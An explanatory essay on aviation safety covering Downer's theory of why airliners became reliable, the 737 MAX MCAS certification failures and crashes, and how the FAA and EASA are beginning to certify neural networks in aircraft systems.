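In most of those accidents, the automation did what its designers had specified and the crew misunderstood it. Airliners very rarely crash simply because their equipment fails. No test could have shown in advance that they would be this reliable, so researchers disagree about how manufacturers achieved it. Other industries could copy them fairly quickly if the reliability came mostly from testing and analysis, but may need decades of their own if it took decades of flying.

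### Downer's argument

In *The Aviation Paradox*, Downer gives service experience most of the credit for making airliners reliable. He argues that testing is limited partly because a test resembles real service only in the respects its designers thought of. To check engines against bird strikes, engineers fire freshly killed birds into them from a cannon, but they still argue about which birds to use, how many and how fast. Such doubts hardly matter for a system that may fail once in 10,000 hours, but they matter a great deal for one that may fail only once in a billion hours. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer calls the progress toward higher reliability a "march of nines". Each extra nine, such as going from 99.99% to 99.999%, requires engineers to foresee circumstances ten times rarer.

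Airliners should therefore fail much more often than their makers calculate, but they don't. Downer argues that this is because regulators actually rely on how earlier aircraft performed, rather than on the calculations. They satisfy themselves that the changes in a new aircraft have made nothing worse, and expect it to do about as well.

Making airliners reliable requires service experience, design stability and what Edward Constant called recursive practice, the repeated cycle of investigating failures and refining the design. Each is of little use alone. Rare faults show up only over millions of hours, so engineers need a large fleet in service to find them. What they learn is often very specific, such as how metal fatigues around one pattern of rivets in damp, salty air, and it is wasted if the next aircraft has a different structure. A stable design also lets a regulator count the old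 aircraft's hours as evidence about the new one. Experience and stability are enough to predict a new airliner's reliability, but improving it takes recursive practice as well.

Airliner design has changed slowly. Spinardi and Slayton (2015) describe more than fifty years of incremental change to the same long-range design, a mostly aluminium tube with swept wings and turbofan engines. Downer says manufacturers let the military try new technology first, even when they lose a commercial advantage by waiting.

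Downer concludes that the industry learned to make one kind of aircraft reliable, and that builders of a very different machine would have to start almost from the beginning. His main example is nuclear power. In 2011 there were only about 400 commercial reactors, of several types and each adapted to its site. Even if all of them had run without an accident since the start of the nuclear age, he says, the record would be about ten times too short to demonstrate the reliability that the American regulator requires. In his 2023 book *Rational Accidents*, he extends the doubt to other technologies that can fail catastrophically, such as deep-sea drilling platforms.

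Service records confirm a bit less than Downer suggests. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, put the A320 family at over 62 million flights, which is roughly 120 million hours. Even if a particular catastrophic failure never happened in that time, the rule of three implies that its rate could still be 25 times the one-in-a-billion limit. The record is much better evidence about all the failures together. The old British allowance for systems, one accident per ten million hours, would have meant about 12 such accidents for the family, and equipment failure was the main cause of far fewer fatal crashes than that. So experience supports the overall figure, which is what matters to passengers, but not the figure for any single system.

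### One crash in 50,000 flights

Downer cites Concorde as an airliner that broke with design stability. It cruised at more than twice the speed of other jets, so it needed a different wing, heat-resistant alloys and a much higher cruising altitude. Only 14 entered service. Between 1976 and 2003 they made about 50,000 flights and had one fatal accident, near Paris on 25 July 2000. Downer concludes that Concorde was at least ten times less reliable than conventional airliners.

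One crash in 50,000 flights is 20 per million, about 38 times Boeing's average for all jets since 1959. But a single crash gives only a very rough estimate of the underlying rate, with a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 110 per million. At the lowest rate in that range, the chance of at least one crash in 50,000 flights would be 2.5%, which is also the chance of one crash or none at the highest rate.

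| Assumed rate | Fatal accidents per million flights | Chance of at least one in 50,000 flights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average for all jets since 1959 | 0.52 | 2.6% |
| Early jets no longer in airline service | 3.04 | 14% |
| Ten times the average | 5.2 | 23% |
| Concorde's own record | 20 | 63% |

The average for all jets is just inside the interval. If Concorde was ten times as dangerous as the average jet, a single crash was about eight times as likely as it would have been if Concorde was exactly average, so the crash is some evidence that Concorde was more dangerous. But Concorde was a 1960s design, and early jets may be a fairer comparison. Using their rate, the factor is only about 1.5. Before the accident, Concorde had a perfect record, which anyone could have used to argue the opposite.

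Downer contrasts Concorde with the Boeing 737, which he says made about 232 million flights over the same period. That figure is probably too high. Boeing delivered its 5,000th 737 in February 2006, so on average at most about 2,500 can have been flying during Concorde's career. To reach Downer's figure, they would have had to average more than nine flights a day each for 27 years, which is a lot even for a short-haul jet. The true count may be nearer half his figure, but this makes little difference to the comparison, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from Concorde's small number of flights.

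The cause of the crash only partly supports the argument. A metal strip that had fallen off another airliner cut one of Concorde's tyres, and a piece of the tyre struck the wing, causing a fuel tank to rupture. According to Himal Southasian's *The Concorde and the nuclear reactor*, tyres had burst on take-off four times between 1979 and 1981. So even this small fleet had exposed the weakness two decades earlier, but the changes that followed didn't go far enough. A fleet of thousands would presumably have had more bursts, making the danger harder to accept.

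### Fly-by-wire, composites and a battery

Airlines have also accepted some large changes on aircraft that fly far more than Concorde did. Downer argues that fly-by-wire and composite materials were not really new when airliners adopted them, because military aircraft had used both for decades. For fly-by-wire, "decades" overstates it, since the A320 entered service only fourteen years after the F-16 first flew. Airbus's programs were also new, with no service record of their own.

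The A320 still ended up about as safe as 737s with conventional controls. It had three fatal crashes in its first four years, which investigators mostly attributed to how the crews handled the aircraft or understood the automation. Early crashes followed by a very good record are roughly what recursive practice would produce, but Airbus evidently didn't have to start over.

Composites, such as plastic reinforced with carbon fibre, are harder to classify. Manufacturers had used them for decades in control surfaces and secondary structures before Boeing built most of the 787's fuselage and wings from them. Flight Safety Foundation (2007) quotes Gary Oakes of Boeing calling the change evolutionary, and Fred Mirgle, who ran a university department of aircraft maintenance, calling the result "a different breed of airplane". GlobalSpec's *Composite Structures, Design, Safety and Innovation* is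 closer to Mirgle's view. It says that aluminium structures became safe largely through trial and error, and that very little of that knowledge carries over to composites.

Downer acknowledges research by Slayton and Spinardi in which many engineers regarded the change as radical. He replies that this only shows how conservative the industry is. This reply makes his theory hard to disprove. If people decide how novel a design was after seeing how it performed, they can call every successful design stable and every failed one a break with tradition.

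The 787's record doesn't settle the question either. The aircraft entered service in 2011 and had its first fatal accident, Air India 171, in June 2025, after roughly five million flights. By the rule of three, that many flights without a fatal accident shows only that the fatal accident rate is probably below 0.6 per million flights, and that limit is slightly above the average rate for all jets.

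The 787's battery is much better evidence for Downer. Boeing chose lithium-ion main batteries, which no airliner had used before, so it had almost no relevant service record when it estimated that one would give off smoke less than once in ten million flight hours. The NTSB noted in February 2013 that this had happened twice in the fleet's first 100,000 hours. Boeing's estimate was too low by a factor of about 200, and if it had been right, the chance of two such events so soon would have been about 1 in 20,000. Nobody died, and the FAA grounded the aircraft until Boeing had redesigned the installation.

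### Explanations that rely less on old designs

Rushby and colleagues give the development process a larger role. In their view, meeting a standard such as DO-178C gives engineers some confidence that a program contains no dangerous faults at all. If *p* is the probability that it has none, and *q* is the chance per flight that a faulty program fails, then:

P(no failure in *n* flights) = *p* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*)ⁿ

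The first term doesn't shrink as the number of flights grows. If *p* is 99%, the program has at least a 99% chance of lasting the fleet's whole life without a dangerous failure, which no feasible test could show.

The weak point of an assessment made before service is the chance that it is wrong. Strigini (2025) imagines an analysis that puts the risk at 1 in 10 million, with a 10% chance that the analysis is wrong and the risk is really 1 in 100. The overall risk is then about 1 in 1,000, almost all of it from the chance of error in the analysis. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how badly such assessments can go wrong.

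Flying reduces that doubt in stages. Suppose engineers are 95% confident that a program has no dangerous faults, and a faulty one would fail once in 10,000 flights. After 10,000 flights without a failure, their confidence should rise to 98%, and after 50,000 to 99.96%. A thousand test flights can therefore justify a few months of service with a small fleet, and if those months go well, they justify a larger fleet. Rushby and colleagues called this the first scientific explanation of how software certification works in industries like aviation, though they had yet to test whether certifiers would accept it or what values of *p* are realistic. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) turned the idea into a method for deciding how fast to expand the use of a new system.

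*A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence* (Littlewood and Wright, 1995) appears to weaken Downer's case for using evidence from earlier aircraft. Its results suggest that even excellent earlier products should raise confidence in a new one only modestly, so most of the evidence for a new airliner's reliability would have to come from its own record. Running the old products for longer doesn't help much, because the main uncertainty is how alike the products are, and learning that takes many products. For instance, if 30 earlier airliner types had all proved safe, the rule of three would still allow up to one type in ten to be unsafe.

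However, Littlewood and Wright treat each product as a new draw from the same family, while a new airliner may keep many of its predecessor's parts. Downer could fairly say that this makes old evidence worth more. Even so, old evidence can raise confidence only so far. In an example about self-driving cars, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) combines 200 failure-free scenarios after a change in operating conditions with up to 1,000 before it. The earlier scenarios raise confidence from 84% to about 90%, where it levels off. That limit depends on what the assessors assumed beforehand.

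### Design, organisations and money

In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues object to equating safety with reliability. The Mars Polar Lander was lost although its legs, engines and software all worked as specified. The software mistook a stray signal from the unfolding legs for a touchdown and shut the engines down too early. Leveson and colleagues want engineers to look for such interactions, remove hazards where they can, and keep a mistake in one place from spreading. Air traffic control contains mistakes by dividing the sky into sectors and leaving enough space between aircraft for controllers to correct them. Leveson and colleagues agree with Downer that technical stability has lowered accident rates, but consider it impractical for most companies that have to compete on innovation.

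Another school credits the people who run hazardous systems with keeping them safe. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others studied what they called high-reliability organisations, including air traffic control and aircraft carriers. They found staff who worried constantly about failure and let whoever knew most about a problem make the decisions. Leveson and colleagues reply that studying organisations chosen for their good records can't show what caused those records. Those organisations also had unusually stable technology, and safety was often their main purpose, which isn't true of a company that sells aircraft.

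Manufacturers have financial and legal reasons to make airliners reliable. Cosgrove's *Innovation, Engineering Practice, and Product Liability in Commercial Aviation* discusses how the threat of lawsuits affects design and maintenance. Downer accepts that incentives matter, since manufacturers put up with old designs partly because a reputation for unreliability could ruin them. He also thinks a company's culture matters, because regulators can't write rules for all the judgements involved. But incentives explain why a company pays for reliability, not how it finds the faults. They also aren't unique to aviation, since the owner of a nuclear plant has plenty to lose too.

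### What would tell the explanations apart

Some of these accounts explain different things. Passenger risk varies widely between countries, which suggests that organisations strongly affect the number of crashes, but this does little to explain why flight-control computers hardly ever fail.

A better test would cover equipment only. Engineers could rate how new each system on an airliner is before it enters service, then compare its predicted failure rate with the actual one. Downer would expect the predictions to hold for familiar systems and fail for new ones, as they did for the 787's battery. If reliability comes mainly from the development process, new systems that went through it properly should do nearly as well as familiar ones from the start. Leveson's account implies that many of the worst surprises would come from combinations of parts that each worked correctly, including old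 parts.

The evidence so far suggests that the development process supplied most of airliners' reliability and service experience supplied the rest. The software faults behind the 777 upset near Perth and Qantas flight 72 got through the full development process and came to light only after years of service, so experience was needed for the last few nines of reliability. The A320's controls were new and worked well enough to carry passengers from the first day, so the process must have supplied most of the other nines. Downer comes close to this view in an essay on the door plug, calling rigorous analysis vital but less and less useful as the reliability target rises. How long the last few nines take depends heavily on the number of flights. Concorde took 27 years to make 50,000 flights, which the world's airlines now make in about half a day.

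## The Boeing 737 MAX and approval by small changes

Regulators rely most on an older airliner's record when a manufacturer updates that airliner instead of designing a new one. A new function in the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software made the record of earlier 737s a poor guide to its safety, and two crashes within five months killed all 346 people on board.

### Why Boeing updated an old design

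The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967. The MAX was its twelfth derivative, and in March 2017 the FAA approved it by amending the old certificate. Section 21.101 of Title 14, the changed product rule, governs such approvals. Parts that have changed, and any parts the changes affect, must meet the safety rules in force when the manufacturer applies. The rest can stay as it was. Even when the change as a whole is significant, the manufacturer may ask to follow an older rule if:

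- the change does not affect the part in question,
- meeting the newer rule would not make the aircraft materially safer, or
- meeting it would be impractical.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how this worked for the MAX. The project paper listed 201 significant changes from the previous generation, and the FAA ruled that together they made the MAX a significantly changed product. Boeing still obtained several exceptions. The best known was for a central display that shows pilots an aircraft's faults in order of urgency. Such displays have been common on new airliner types since 1982, but Boeing argued that the cost made adding one to the MAX impractical, and the FAA agreed. An internal presentation from 2012 had suggested asking Boeing's finance staff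 "how to structure our cost story".

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, whose new engines were expected to use up to 15% less fuel. A month later the head of Boeing's airliner business told employees that Boeing would probably design a new small aircraft instead of putting new engines on the 737. In the spring of 2011 American Airlines, which had bought only Boeings for more than a decade, warned Boeing that it was about to order hundreds of Airbuses. That August Boeing launched the MAX, a 737 with new engines. One industry analyst estimated that new engines would cost about $3 billion and a new aircraft about $10 billion.

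Airlines liked the MAX partly because their pilots could switch to it cheaply. The FAA grades the training that pilots need for a new version of a familiar aircraft from A to E. Boeing designed the MAX to need no more than Level B, which pilots can complete on a computer, without a simulator. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Any new feature that pilots had to practise in a simulator could therefore cost Boeing a lot of money.

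### How MCAS gained power

The MAX's engines were too big to fit under the wings in the old position, so Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. This made the nose tend to rise more at high angles of attack. In one test manoeuvre, a steep, tightening turn at high speed, the control column became lighter as pilots pulled it, which the FAA's rules don't allow. Boeing tried small metal vanes on the wings, but they didn't solve the problem, so it added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down.

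MCAS originally operated only when the aircraft had both a high angle of attack and a high load factor, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before certification, test pilots found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. Controls have less effect at low speed, so Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. An aircraft can approach a low-speed stall without a high load factor, so Boeing also removed the load-factor condition. After that, a false angle-of-attack reading alone could activate MCAS.

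The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, switching sensors between flights. Such sensors stick out of the fuselage near the nose, where birds and ground equipment can hit them. CNN counted at least 216 reports to the FAA since 2004 of sensors that had failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment.

MCAS could also operate repeatedly. If a pilot used the trim switches on the control wheel to bring the nose back up, MCAS stopped, reset itself and could push the nose down again five seconds later. In June 2016 a test pilot noticed that MCAS was undoing his trim. When an engineer asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was faulty, a colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. A review meeting later that month concluded that MCAS's effect would be small compared with the other symptoms of a faulty sensor, and that no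 redesign was needed.

### The pilot as backup

Boeing assumed pilots would treat a false activation as a runaway stabiliser, a fault they already trained for, and switch off the stabiliser's electric motor. FAA guidance assumed they would recognise and respond to such a fault within about four seconds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, found no studies that supported the guidance on reaction times (*Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System*, 2019).

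Boeing had evidence that a four-second response was optimistic. In November 2012 it tested the failure on two of its test pilots in a simulator. One dealt with it in about four seconds, with help from the other crew member. The second pilot took more than ten seconds and found the result catastrophic. An engineer then asked whether to design MCAS for a catastrophic failure, since some pilots might not recognise the problem quickly enough. Boeing recorded the ten-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but told the House committee that it could find no record of sharing them with the FAA.

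Boeing instead rated a false activation as major in ordinary flight and hazardous in more extreme manoeuvres. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out a design that one faulty sensor could trigger. Boeing had finished its analysis of failure combinations before the 2016 redesign and didn't repeat it. It also judged repeated activations to be no worse than one. When Indonesian investigators tested repeated activations in a simulator, the control column became too heavy to move after two that the pilot had not countered.

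The "hazardous" rating was based on the assumption that pilots had trained to recognise the problem. But Boeing employees had decided in 2013 to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing function, speed trim, because calling it new might have a "greater certification and training impact". On 30 March 2016, Boeing's managers approved the more powerful version. About three hours later, the 737's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the pilot did. A jury acquitted the pilot of fraud in 2022. Boeing says it told regulators and airlines about MCAS many times, by name. The committee accepts that Boeing didn't hide the system's existence from regulators, but pilots learned of it only after the first crash.

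### The first crash and the decision to keep flying

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX with a newly fitted, faulty sensor pitched down repeatedly on a flight to Jakarta. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to switch off the stabiliser motor. They landed safely, but the captain didn't mention the stabiliser in the maintenance log. The next morning, a different crew flew the same aircraft on Lion Air flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

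On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive that told crews to use the runaway-stabiliser procedure but didn't mention MCAS. Boeing explained MCAS to airlines three days later. At a meeting with American Airlines pilots that month, a Boeing official said a software fix would take perhaps six weeks.

In December the FAA estimated that, even with the emergency directive, leaving MCAS unchanged would lead to about 15 more fatal crashes over the 30-year life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, killing more than 2,900 people. If each aircraft flew 60,000 hours over its life, that would be one crash per 19 million flight hours, a rate about 50 times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition.

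The FAA let the MAX keep flying and expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019. The risk over such a short period looked much smaller. If 400 aircraft each flew 250 hours a month for seven months, they would fly 700,000 hours in total. On the FAA's figures, the chance of another crash in that time would be about 4%.

However, those figures assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly. Only two crews were known to have faced the fault. One had crashed, and the other had needed a third pilot's help. The directive should have improved the odds, but nobody knew by how much. If one crew in ten failed to respond correctly, the same calculation gives about 150 crashes over the fleet's life and a 30% chance of one before the fix.

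Stephen Dickson, who later headed the FAA, told the committee that the agency had not known the root cause at the time. In a written answer, he said the agency did know after the Lion Air crash that a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the two crashes, bringing the fleet to 387.

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. One of its sensors began giving false readings just after take-off, and MCAS activated four times. This crew did switch off the stabiliser motor, but the aircraft was flying so fast, with the engines still at take-off power, that the pilots could not turn the stabiliser by hand against the force of the air. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The procedure in the directive could work only if the crew used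 it early enough. China grounded the MAX first, and the FAA followed on 13 March.

### Who was responsible

Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash listed nine contributing factors. According to Molloy's summary in *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), Boeing set off the chain of events, but the crash would not have happened without the other factors. DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019) also reports a combination of mechanical problems, design problems and inadequate pilot training. The sensor had come from a Florida repair shop that later lost its FAA approval, and the next crew had no warning because the previous crew's log was incomplete.

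Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, concentrated on MCAS. American and French investigators agreed that MCAS was central but objected that the report paid too little attention to how the crew flew the aircraft. Both Lion Air pilots and the Ethiopian captain had more than 4,000 hours on 737s, though the Ethiopian first officer had only 207. Better-trained crews might have saved either aircraft. But crew mistakes do little to excuse the design, because Boeing designed the MAX to sell around the world and made pilots the main protection against a fault they did not know existed.

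The FAA's oversight relied heavily on Boeing employees. Under an arrangement called Organization Designation Authorization, the agency authorises some of a manufacturer's staff to check on its behalf that a design meets the rules. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans. It initially kept the two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but delegated their final approval too in the last few months before certification.

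The FAA can't employ specialists in every part of every new aircraft. A manufacturer's engineers usually know its design best, but they also depend on the company for their careers. AINonline's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports that the joint review found "undue pressures" on Boeing's authorised staff. One of them asked in 2015 whether a single faulty sensor could set off MCAS, but the question didn't lead to a change.

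The FAA also had opportunities to notice the problem. Boeing had given it information about MCAS, but in pieces to separate groups. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought that if the FAA's engineers had seen all of it, they would probably have demanded a special examination and discovered that the stabiliser could overpower the pilot's elevator controls. An unfinished FAA review after the Lion Air crash found gaps in Boeing's information but no breach of the regulations.

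Experts disagree about whether treating the MAX as a new type would have made it safer. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary reported that everyone it asked said a new certificate would not have led to closer scrutiny or a safer aircraft. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called this "utterly incorrect", pointing to the modern alerting systems that the amended certificate had allowed Boeing to leave out. The engineer is probably right about the alerts, which might have made the emergencies less confusing. But MCAS was a change to the aircraft, so Boeing had to assess it even under the amended certificate. A new certificate would have helped with MCAS only if it had led someone to question the assumption about pilots.

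### Where the 737's record stopped applying

In fifty years of 737 flying, pilots had been able to deal with a runaway stabiliser, which gave Boeing's assumptions a real basis. But that record showed little about how they would cope with MCAS. A classic runaway is one continuous movement, whereas MCAS moved the stabiliser in bursts, stopping when the pilot trimmed and then starting again. The false reading that triggered MCAS also set off a stall warning and made the airspeed and altitude displays disagree. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column interrupted a nose-down runaway, but Boeing had disabled this protection while MCAS was operating.

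The sensors' record had the same limitation. On earlier 737s, a bad angle-of-attack reading mainly caused false warnings and faulty displays. On the MAX, it could also move the largest control surface on the tail, so a failure that airlines had tolerated for decades became deadly even though the sensor was no less reliable.

Boeing made a series of changes that each looked small. It moved the engines, added software, let that software work at lower speeds and removed a few lines from a manual. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule. It found that the rule worked for separate changes but did not properly cover how changes add up, how they interact with older systems, or what they demand of the crew. Downer points out that regulators can never perfectly define a light modification. The manufacturer's own judgement therefore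 matters, and Boeing had a commercial interest in calling the change small.

This doesn't mean that the danger was impossible to foresee. Boeing had already put a safer version of MCAS on an Air Force refuelling tanker based on the 767. The version it produced after the crashes resembles the tanker's:

| | Air Force tanker | MAX at the time of the crashes | MAX after the redesign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
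| Angle-of-attack sensors | At least two | One at a time | Two, which the computers compare |
| Activations | One at a time | Repeated | One each time the angle of attack becomes too high |
| Effect of pulling back on the column | Turns MCAS off | Does not stop it | Can always outweigh it |

### The redesign and the 2020 law

In its review for the MAX's return to service, the FAA listed the single sensor and the repeated commands first among the safety issues. The new software switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight if the two sensors differ by 5.5 degrees or more. The FAA also required simulator training, which Boeing had tried to avoid. It lifted the grounding in November 2020, two years after the Boeing official had talked of six weeks, and EASA followed in January 2021.

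In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that can move the controls without a pilot's command. The FAA may not delegate approval of a critical or novel feature until it has checked assumptions about how people will respond. Since 2022 it has also had to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf.

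Other parts of the law are not yet fully in force in 2026. A 2024 rule requires manufacturers to run formal safety management systems, which look for hazards across the whole company, but gives existing manufacturers until 2027 to comply. The law also barred the FAA from certifying airliners without modern crew alerting after December 2022. Congress then exempted the last two MAX versions, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, on condition that Boeing add a further check on angle-of-attack data and a way to silence false stall warnings. Airlines must fit these improvements to older MAXs within three years of the MAX 10's certification. The FAA had not certified the MAX 10 by the end of 2025, so the deadline will be late 2028 at the earliest.

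The joint review had recommended revising the changed product rule so that regulators would assess every change for its effect on the whole aircraft, including the crew. It also recommended criteria for deciding when a design is too old to update and needs a new certificate. The law required the FAA to work on revising the rule with other countries' regulators, who apply much the same rule. By early 2025, more than four years after the law passed, the FAA had not amended it.

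## How regulators are approaching systems that learn from data

Boeing's engineers could read and explain every line of MCAS's code. Their mistakes were in their assumptions about sensors and pilots. A neural network's behaviour comes from numbers that a computer adjusted while working through examples, so even its developers can't explain it line by line. Regulators are therefore starting with networks that stop learning before installation and do jobs where a failure would cause little harm. As of late 2026, no airliner is publicly known to carry a certified neural network in its flight systems.

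### What the existing rules can't check

DO-178C depends on tracing requirements to code. If the spoilers must stay closed in the air, an engineer can point to the lines of code that keep them closed. A network that finds runways in camera images has no such lines. It multiplies the brightness of each pixel by numbers called weights, adds up the results and repeats this through many layers. No single weight implements a requirement. The FAA says in its AI roadmap that this breaks the link between requirements and implementation, because the lowest-level requirements are the learned algorithm itself.

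The standard's measure of thorough testing, code coverage, also stops working for neural networks. In an ordinary program, coverage shows which branches of the code the tests missed. But Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree. A single test case can therefore achieve 100% coverage while showing almost nothing about how the network will respond to another image.

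Developers often reply that a frozen network is at least predictable. Kyle Ford of the avionics company Collins Aerospace told an industry panel in 2025 that once Collins has trained and verified a model, the same input always gives the same output (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*). That is true, but a camera never takes exactly the same picture twice, and a small change in the picture can change the output.

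### Learning assurance

EASA's answer is "learning assurance", a planned set of activities for finding and correcting errors in the learning process. Developers must also show that the network performs well enough on inputs it has never met. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, going down from the aircraft's requirements to the code and back up through testing. A joint research project in 2020 added another V for data and training, according to EASA, which makes a W. For a camera system that finds runways, the work would go roughly like this:

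1. Engineers write the requirements and define the operating domain, meaning the conditions in which the network has to work. These might include the width of the runway, the angle of approach, the light and the weather.
2. They collect images that cover the domain, label them and check the labels. They keep some images for training, some for tuning and some for a final test.
3. They train the network and measure its errors on the test images, including how much it reacts to small disturbances such as camera noise.
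4. They freeze the network and convert it to run on the aircraft's computer, which is much less powerful than the machines that trained it. They then check that the conversion hasn't changed its behaviour.
5. They test the complete system against the original requirements and arrange to record data in service.

Much of the difficulty shifts to showing that the data cover the system's operating domain, the range of conditions it is meant to work in. If a domain has six conditions and each can take ten values, there are a million combinations to cover. Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby Aviation, which is developing an electric air taxi, told the same panel that proving the data represent the whole domain is hard but manageable. People also have to list the conditions that define the domain, and they can leave out ones they didn't think of. Downer's objection to bird-strike tests applies here too.

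By the rule of three, a network must handle 300,000 independent cases without an error to show that it gets fewer than 1 in 100,000 wrong. Developers could collect that many images, but consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so an hour of video contains far fewer independent cases than frames.

### Monitors and simpler backups

Developers can also use a conventional program to monitor the network. If the network's output goes outside fixed limits, or the aircraft leaves the operating domain, this run-time monitor switches to a simpler backup. If a network gave a dangerous output once in 10,000 hours and the monitor missed one in 1,000 of these, one would get through every 10 million hours.

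That calculation assumes the monitor is good at catching the errors this network makes. A monitor could easily reject a runway position a kilometre from the one on the map. An error of 20 metres is harder to catch because it looks plausible, but on a runway 45 metres wide it could put an airliner's outer wheels over the edge.

The FAA asks why such designs don't use the backup all the time if it can guarantee safety. Often the backup is safe but can't complete the task. Abandoning the landing and climbing away is a good response to an unreliable landing system, as long as the aircraft has enough fuel. It is harder to think of an equally simple backup for a network that keeps an unstable aircraft under control.

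Research has not yet settled how much credit run-time monitors should receive in certification. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report on an American project that ran from 2021 to 2024, assessed run-time monitoring among other methods. It still recommended new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

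### The FAA's roadmap

The FAA published its AI roadmap in August 2024. Trung Pham, the agency's chief adviser on AI, said in *I'm Here to Learn* (Adams, 2024) that it took 18 months to write. The roadmap distinguishes learned systems, which developers train and then freeze, from learning systems, which keep changing in use. The FAA can assess a learned system before it flies, and assess each update before airlines install it. It can't do this for a learning system, because the system would soon differ from the version it approved. It would have to approve the way the system learns.

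In the 2000s NASA flew a learning system on a modified F-15 fighter, using a neural network that adjusted the flight controls in the air, and then simulated a jammed tail surface. John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes reported in 2007 that the network generally improved the aircraft's response in pitch, but also made the aircraft tend to rock from side to side as the pilot tried to correct it. The FAA gives learning systems a lower priority and expected them to remain in basic research for more than three years.

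The FAA wants to start using learned systems in functions whose failure would have only minor effects, and in experimental aircraft and small drones. It intends to move up the design assurance levels as it gains experience. It works out each project's requirements with the manufacturer and records them in an "issue paper". It hopes to draw general rules from these papers later.

In an early test, Collins replaced a slow calculation with a small neural network in a function that recommends a cruising altitude. The pilot can ignore the advice, so the function is only Level D. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, its operating domain, its training data and its test results. Evans reports that the two worked together for more than a year. They agreed on how Collins could show that the network meets the rules, and the FAA approved an issue paper recording the agreement. Bezzecchi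 and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, see this as proof that existing processes can handle machine learning. It is fair evidence for Level D, but DO-178C requires far less there than at Level A. Ford said the function wasn't a new capability and the aim was to test the approval process.

The FAA estimated in 2024 that methods for highly critical learned systems "might be possible in three to five years", with focused research. It also set itself some nearer deadlines:

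- by September 2025, training for its staff on the weaknesses of AI in aircraft,
- by December 2025, studies of unexpected behaviour, of testing whole systems and of monitoring them in operation,
- by March 2026, at least one paper turning the lessons of individual projects into stable policy,
- by June 2026, a study of mathematical methods for analysing learned systems.

It is unclear from the public record whether the FAA met these. It kept meeting with industry, and *AI Verification Tools* (Agogino, 2025), presented at one of those meetings that August, summarised NASA's research. The roadmap gave no date for the formal guidance that manufacturers most want.

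### EASA's levels and proposals

EASA began earlier, with a first roadmap in February 2020, and set out to write general guidance before approving applications. It sorts AI by how the work is shared with people, as EASA (2026) explained to Asian and Pacific regulators in September:

| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | Don't interact with it directly |
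| 1 | Assists with information or decisions | Decide and act |
| 2 | Makes some decisions or takes some actions automatically | Work with it and oversee it |
| 3 | Runs automated operations | Have little or no chance to intervene in real time |

These levels don't measure how dangerous a failure would be, so engineers still need to assign a design assurance level separately. For example, a Level 1 assistant that gives pilots a wrong take-off speed could cause a crash. EASA said it would at first accept learned components only at design assurance levels below A and B, which rules out functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. A learned component doesn't qualify for a lower design assurance level just because it is a small part of a larger system.

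In November 2025 EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, which would apply the requirements of the EU's AI Act to aviation. They cover assurance, human factors and ethics. According to *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, Avionics and Testing Innovations' repost of EASA's announcement, the proposal is for Levels 1 and 2. It includes systems that learn from labelled examples or find patterns in unlabelled data, but leaves generative AI for later. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that the proposal also encourages controlled experiments in lower-risk areas.

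The consultation closed in March 2026. In September EASA had not yet published its responses, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A further proposal, which EASA had planned for 2026, will fit the general requirements into the rules for particular parts of aviation. Until then, EASA attaches special conditions to individual projects.

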